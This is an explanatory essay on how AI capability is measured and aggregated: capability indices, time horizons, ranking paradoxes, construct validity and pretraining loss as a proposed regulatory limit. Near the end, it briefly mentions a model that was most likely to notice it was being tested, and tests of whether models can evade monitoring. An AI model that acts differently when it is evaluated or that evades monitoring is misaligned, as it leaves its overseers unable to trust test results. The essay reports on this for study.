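A more demanding test is to predict METR's time horizons, which are durations rather than benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from the composite capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models. Capability and time horizons both rise with release date, so part of the agreement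 reflects general progress, but the composite still predicted time horizons better than most individual benchmarks did.

The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The current index uses 41 benchmarks and rescales the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

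Ho and colleagues modelled capability as a single number to see whether the simplest model would be informative, without arguing that capability really is one number. They use the model's prediction errors to look for specialisation. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. They also acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the underlying results would be the same.

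Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that "highly specialized" models may get low scores "despite being very capable within their domain". It therefore calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the general index. If a model has a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155, its mathematics scores are those expected of a model with a general index of 160. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the scaling makes every domain appear to improve at the same overall pace, so these indices can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

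### Benchmarks as elections

Another way to combine benchmarks is to count wins and ignore the sizes of the scores. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Such a ranking has the same weaknesses as a voting system.

In their example, nine tasks rank three models:

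| Number of tasks | Original ranking | After adding Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

A model gets one win each time it ranks above another model on a task. At first, Models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each, and Model 3 has seven. Model 4 then joins, losing to Model 2 on all nine tasks but beating Model 1 on three. This puts Model 2 ahead with 19 wins to Model 1's 16 (Zhang and Hardt print 17), although the order of the first three models has not changed on any task.

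Comparing two models at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the results can form a cycle. In the original ranking, Model 1 beats Model 2 on six of the nine tasks, Model 2 beats Model 3 on seven, and Model 3 beats Model 1 on five, so there is no overall winner.

Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about voting, shows that no rule for combining task rankings can avoid every such problem. A rule must let a single task decide the whole ranking if it meets three conditions: it produces a consistent ranking from any combination of task rankings, it puts one model above another whenever all the tasks do, and its order of two models doesn't depend on how the tasks rank a third.

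Average scores avoid this difficulty, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. But a ranking by average depends on how spread out the scores are on each task. Suppose Model A scores 90 and 60 on two tests with two answer options per question, and Model B scores 70 and 75. A leads on average, 75 to 72.5. If random answers then replace half the answer key for the first test, the expected scores on it fall to 70 for A and 60 for B. A is still better on that test, but B now leads overall, 67.5 to 65.

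Zhang and Hardt measured how far changes of this kind could move models in the rankings of 18 real benchmarks, and found that benchmarks whose tasks rank models more differently are also more sensitive to these changes. A suite of identical tasks would be perfectly stable but would add nothing to a single test. Their measure of sensitivity is the largest change they could produce, so it describes the worst case rather than the typical one. The result still suggests that a benchmark's overall ranking depends more on arbitrary choices when the abilities it covers are more independent.

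Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that real benchmarks don't produce every possible combination of rankings. They treat the measures as voters and look for cases in which the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. For example, the models might run from small and fast to large and accurate, where speed would rank the small models highest and accuracy the large ones. When the models can be lined up this way, majority comparisons between them are always consistent.

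In HELM MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects with several measures for each, this condition held for every subject in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, or 41%. Results can also be circular. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Gordienko and colleagues found such a circle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched many sets of three measures, so circles are easy to find but may not appear in a typical comparison. The disagreements also come from mixing accuracy with efficiency. When measures share a strong common dimension, as most accuracy benchmarks do, there is far less room for them to rank models differently.

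### Whether the scale has equal steps

Even if all benchmarks ranked models identically, a single number might be a poor measure of how much models have improved. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark results can show which model is better, but not by how much. Saying that progress is speeding up or slowing down requires a scale on which every unit represents the same improvement, as with degrees of temperature.

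In the capabilities index, the logistic curve σ determines the size of those units. Scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are one unit apart, so successive models with those scores have improved steadily. In percentage points, the gains are 23, 15 and 7, so progress has slowed. The data give little reason to prefer either reading. Lewis points to a comparison in the Rosetta Stone paper, where a straight line cut off at the top and bottom fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864).

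Time horizons show how much the choice of scale can matter. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about that long. The time horizon of Opus 4.6 is 719 minutes. The increase is larger than all progress up to Opus 4.5 when measured in minutes, but it is only 1.3 doublings among many. Lewis finds the comparison in minutes absurd as a description of capability, and suggests that task times grow exponentially with difficulty for people too.

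This criticism doesn't affect the order of the models. Lewis found that the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the same models, so the broad picture hardly depends on the exact intervals. The criticism matters more for claims about acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' yearly gain nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 units to 0.69. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as models trained for reasoning, and Lewis suggests that these benchmarks may have made the scale favour those models' strengths. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which fits this explanation, but Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The acceleration may also be a false positive, since the detection method reported one in 38% of simulated histories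 that had none.

The equation defines the scale's units by the benchmark scores they predict, so a steady trend in those units describes benchmark performance. Reading it as a steady trend in intelligence or usefulness as well requires assumptions that can't be tested with the scores. Epoch AI therefore goes further than the evidence supports when it describes a ten-point gain as equally impressive, in theory, anywhere on the scale.

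### Uses for a number and for a profile

A single number works well for tracking general progress over several years, because the differences over that time are large enough to show up under most ways of weighting the benchmarks. It is also a good first filter. Someone choosing among 50 models can discard the 40 with the lowest general scores at little risk, unless the job is so specialised that a low-ranking model might be the best at it.

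A single number is much less useful for choosing among the remaining ten. Their general scores are close together, so weights, missing results and noise can determine the order. The buyer needs the separate scores, preferably on tasks like their own. Separate scores are also necessary when one weakness makes the whole result useless. For example, an engineer who needs working parts should first set minimum scores for executability and precision, then compare the models that meet them.

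For a CAD benchmark, the most useful single figure would be the share of all attempts that run and meet the required standards for shape and design. This figure has a concrete meaning and counts failed programs as failures. Explaining a low result would still require the separate scores, because a model that writes faulty code for good designs needs different work from one whose code runs reliably but builds the wrong part.

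## How an evaluation's design defines capability

Even a simple pass rate for CAD designs depends on the tolerances, features and prompts that the benchmark's designers choose. Every benchmark involves similar choices, which determine the capability its scores measure.

METR's time horizons depend on which human attempts are counted. METR defines a task's length as the average time of the people who completed it, which excludes failed attempts, just as a CAD benchmark's quality scores exclude programs that crashed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. How failed attempts are treated therefore affects estimates of what a model can do today much more than estimates of how fast models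 are improving.

The choice of test items can have a similar effect. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long 228 software tasks took humans with how hard the tasks were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that took humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On a benchmark with many tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, a small improvement could look like a breakthrough.

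### Construct validity

Unlike height, an ability such as reasoning can't be measured directly, so psychologists call it a construct. A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability its designers say it measures.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct number. A model that sets up every calculation correctly but multiplies badly will fail, so the score measures arithmetic as well as reasoning. The paper suggests letting models answer with an expression that the scoring software evaluates, so that the benchmark would measure a different ability with the same questions.

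A benchmark's questions can also narrow the ability it measures. AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

To find out how often designers deal with such problems, Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They started with 46,114 articles, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model narrowed these to 522, from which 29 experts selected and reviewed 445.

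Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the phenomenon being measured combined several abilities. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. At least 39% took some of their test items from easily available data, and 12.3% took all of them from it. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. A CAD benchmark that reports three dimensions without a correlation or an uncertainty interval is typical of the field by these standards.

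The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read the same 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 after correcting for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences.

One of its eight recommendations is to let models retry when a strict output format causes failures, as *Text2CAD-Bench* did. The most relevant one here is to identify the components of an ability and measure them separately. But publishing three separate scores doesn't show that they measure three abilities. That takes evidence that tests of the same ability agree (convergent validity) and that tests of different abilities agree less (discriminant validity). Kearns treats these two kinds of evidence as the core of construct validity.

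In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to check both. The tester measures each ability by at least two methods and compares all the correlations. In CAD, for example, software and a judge model could each score both precision and design understanding. If the two precision scores correlated at 0.8, and the judge's scores for precision and design correlated at 0.5, precision would look distinct from design. If the two correlations were swapped, the scores would depend more on the grading method than on the ability being graded. *Text2CAD-Bench* can't make this comparison on its L4 products, because the same judge gave all the quality scores.

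### Inferring dimensions from scores

The most common way to define capabilities from score tables is to run factor analysis or a similar method and name the resulting dimensions. Its great advantage is that the data can prove the designer wrong. In Ilić and Gignac's analysis, for instance, two abilities that researchers of human intelligence treat as separate merged into one.

The main weakness is that the dimensions depend on which models and questions are in the table. No analysis can find an ability that none of the benchmarks test, and two benchmarks can correlate for reasons unrelated to ability. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from existing benchmarks and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, so some of the agreement between benchmarks may come from shared questions or formats. The analyst also has to name the dimensions, and a name like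 "reasoning" can suggest more than the correlations support.

### Fixing dimensions in advance

A designer can instead start from a theory of what tasks require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026, does this with 18 scales, in a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). *Scales++* (2025) lists the 16 of these scales that it uses to choose smaller test sets. They include logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning, verbal comprehension, understanding other minds, and five kinds of knowledge, such as natural science and everyday facts.

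GPT-4o annotates each test question. For each ability, it uses a detailed rubric to rate from 0 to 5 how much of that ability the question demands. A question about rotating a bracket might get a 4 for spatial reasoning and a 1 for social science. Because the ratings describe the question, they don't depend on how many models solve it.

To find a model's ability on a scale, the analyst groups the questions by their rating on that scale and measures how often the model succeeds at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model solves 95% of questions at level 1 of spatial reasoning, 85% at level 2, 60% at level 3, 35% at level 4 and 10% at level 5. Its success rate falls to 50% at about level 3.4. The analyst has to keep the other demands low, for example by using only questions on which spatial reasoning has the highest rating. Otherwise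 a model that lacked the necessary knowledge would appear bad at spatial reasoning. The analyst repeats this for each scale to get the model's profile.

The strongest evidence for the scales is that they help predict success on new tasks. A statistical model is trained on past results to estimate a language model's chance of success from the 18 ratings. Across 15 language models and 63 tasks, it predicted success better than methods that worked directly from the text of the questions, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data. The demand scales allow predictions for a new benchmark from the text of its questions, whereas BenchPress can't predict scores on a benchmark until some models have taken it.

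The scales could predict performance well even if models didn't have 18 separate abilities. If every model that gained a level in logical reasoning also gained one in the other scales, a single number would describe the models just as well, even though the questions still differed in 18 ways. To test for this, an analyst would need to know how the abilities correlate across many models. The method also relies on GPT-4o to recognise what makes a question hard, and language models sometimes fail at things that look easy. The scales also don't cover everything that matters in CAD, since none of them directly measures whether a model's code will run in a particular library.

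In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) count an AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their dimensions from psychology's Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which researchers built from decades of factor analyses of test results. The theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

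The definition uses ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, that the theory of human abilities covers.

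*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the approach highly for its long history of test construction and its precise standard of comparison. A profile of ten scores also shows where a model falls short. But the definition leaves open whether a model only has to do well when prompted or must also act on its own initiative.

Equal weights are harder to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories. Its speed still adds nine points to the total, even though a system that can't retain anything new hardly seems generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) examines how the total depends on the averaging rule, using a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

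Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

A generalised mean of domain scores with exponent p is the ordinary average when p = 1, and lower values of p penalise weak domains more. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets 90% at p = 1, 81% at p = 0.5, and 0% at p = 0. Whether such a system counts as close to AGI therefore depends on the choice of p, and test results can't determine which value is right.

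More fundamentally, the ten domains describe how people differ from one another. Storing memories and retrieving them are separate domains because some people are better at one than the other. Language models are built and trained differently from people, so their abilities may group in other ways, as Ilić and Gignac's results suggest. The list is a good checklist of what an educated adult can do, but it isn't evidence that models have ten dimensions.

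### Perplexity as a single measure

At the other extreme, capability can be defined as one quantity. On November 22, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested a way to measure it. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable, in this sense, superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

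Perplexity comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the model gives the N tokens that actually occur probabilities p₁ to p_N, its log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

and its perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. On average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

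Pachocki argues that the intelligence of current models comes mainly from this stage, and that later methods mostly draw on it. Perplexity summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It might therefore give early warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732.

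Good evidence supports part of this argument. Perplexity predicted benchmark rankings fairly well in the train-before-test experiment, at least for models without instruction tuning.

But recent progress looks different when measured by perplexity than by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's losses for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. If capability is defined by perplexity, those three years brought almost no progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose a great deal over the same period, and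 since February 2026 it has not sped up as sharply as the fall in loss.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit, the first being that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. The table compares losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. The figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), published by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

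| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies' losses are not comparable because each company uses its own data and units. Among OpenAI's models, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

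Even so, loss and capability are closely related. Across the ten Claude models for which 凤凰网 gives both figures, they correlate at −0.98 (95% interval −0.99 to −0.90), and the correlation is still −0.95 among the seven from 2026. Yet Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss but differ by 10.5 points on the index, more than the 9.5 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Two measures can therefore correlate almost perfectly across a company's models even when its developers can raise one without changing the other.

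That is a minor problem for someone tracking progress but a serious one for a regulator. A correlation describes models that developers built when loss was not restricted. If a regulator restricted loss, developers would have a reason to look for ways to raise capability without lowering loss.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse on purpose. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train on additional objectives, without harming the finished model. They would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To lower a score on the capabilities index, however, they would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

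The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Four Claude models that went through the later training stages together had misalignment scores of 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest pretrained model to the largest, where lower is better. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges, because there are only four models and the one with the best score was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

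A more practical obstacle is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. The loss per token is 0.90 if one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, but 0.69 if another's splits it into 1,300. The lower figure is within the range that Pachocki associates with transformative capabilities. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raises this problem because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters easily solves it, provided that everyone uses the same text.

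Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add a capabilities index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's proposal also mentions "other measurements", so the two positions are closer than they appear in the debate. Kaplan's combination is the better basis for a limit because a developer would find it harder to satisfy all four measures without holding back. However, someone has to decide what to do when the measures conflict.

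### What to report with a claim of independence

However designers define their dimensions, a claim that the dimensions are independent is a claim about correlations, and readers need enough data to check it. The most useful data to publish are the results for every model on every prompt, including failures. Readers can then calculate scores per attempt and scores on matched tasks, which are the prompts that two models both completed. Both scores are necessary because leaving out failures distorts the correlations, and so does counting them as zero.

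Designers should also decide in advance how weak a correlation has to be to count as independence. If they accept anything between −0.3 and +0.3, they need 44 models for the 95% interval to fit within those limits, even if the observed correlation is exactly zero. They should describe the range of models and repeat the calculation for models of similar strength, since the correlation may be quite different among those models.

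Noise in the judge's scores makes abilities look more independent than they are. Having the judge score the same designs twice would reveal this noise but not a consistent bias, so people should also rate a sample of the designs.

The last requirement is that designers state the correlations they expect and check them on models released later, because a pattern found in one set of models may be partly due to chance.

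*Text2CAD-Bench* meets few of these requirements.

| What to report | *Text2CAD-Bench* |
|---|---|
| Scores per attempt | Readers can calculate them from the averages and invalidity rates |
| Scores on matched tasks | Suggested for future benchmarks, but not given |
| Correlations with intervals | None |
| Range of models | Seven general-purpose models on L4, with no comparison of narrower and wider ranges |
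| Judge's reliability | Described as consistent with human ratings, but without a coefficient |
| Results on new models | None in the original; a later rerun by a related team covered L1 and L2, where executability and overlap correlated positively |

Meeting them would not take a much larger benchmark. Running 44 models once on the 100 L4 prompts would take 4,400 attempts, not counting retries. Running the original seven models on all 600 examples with one style of prompt took 4,200.
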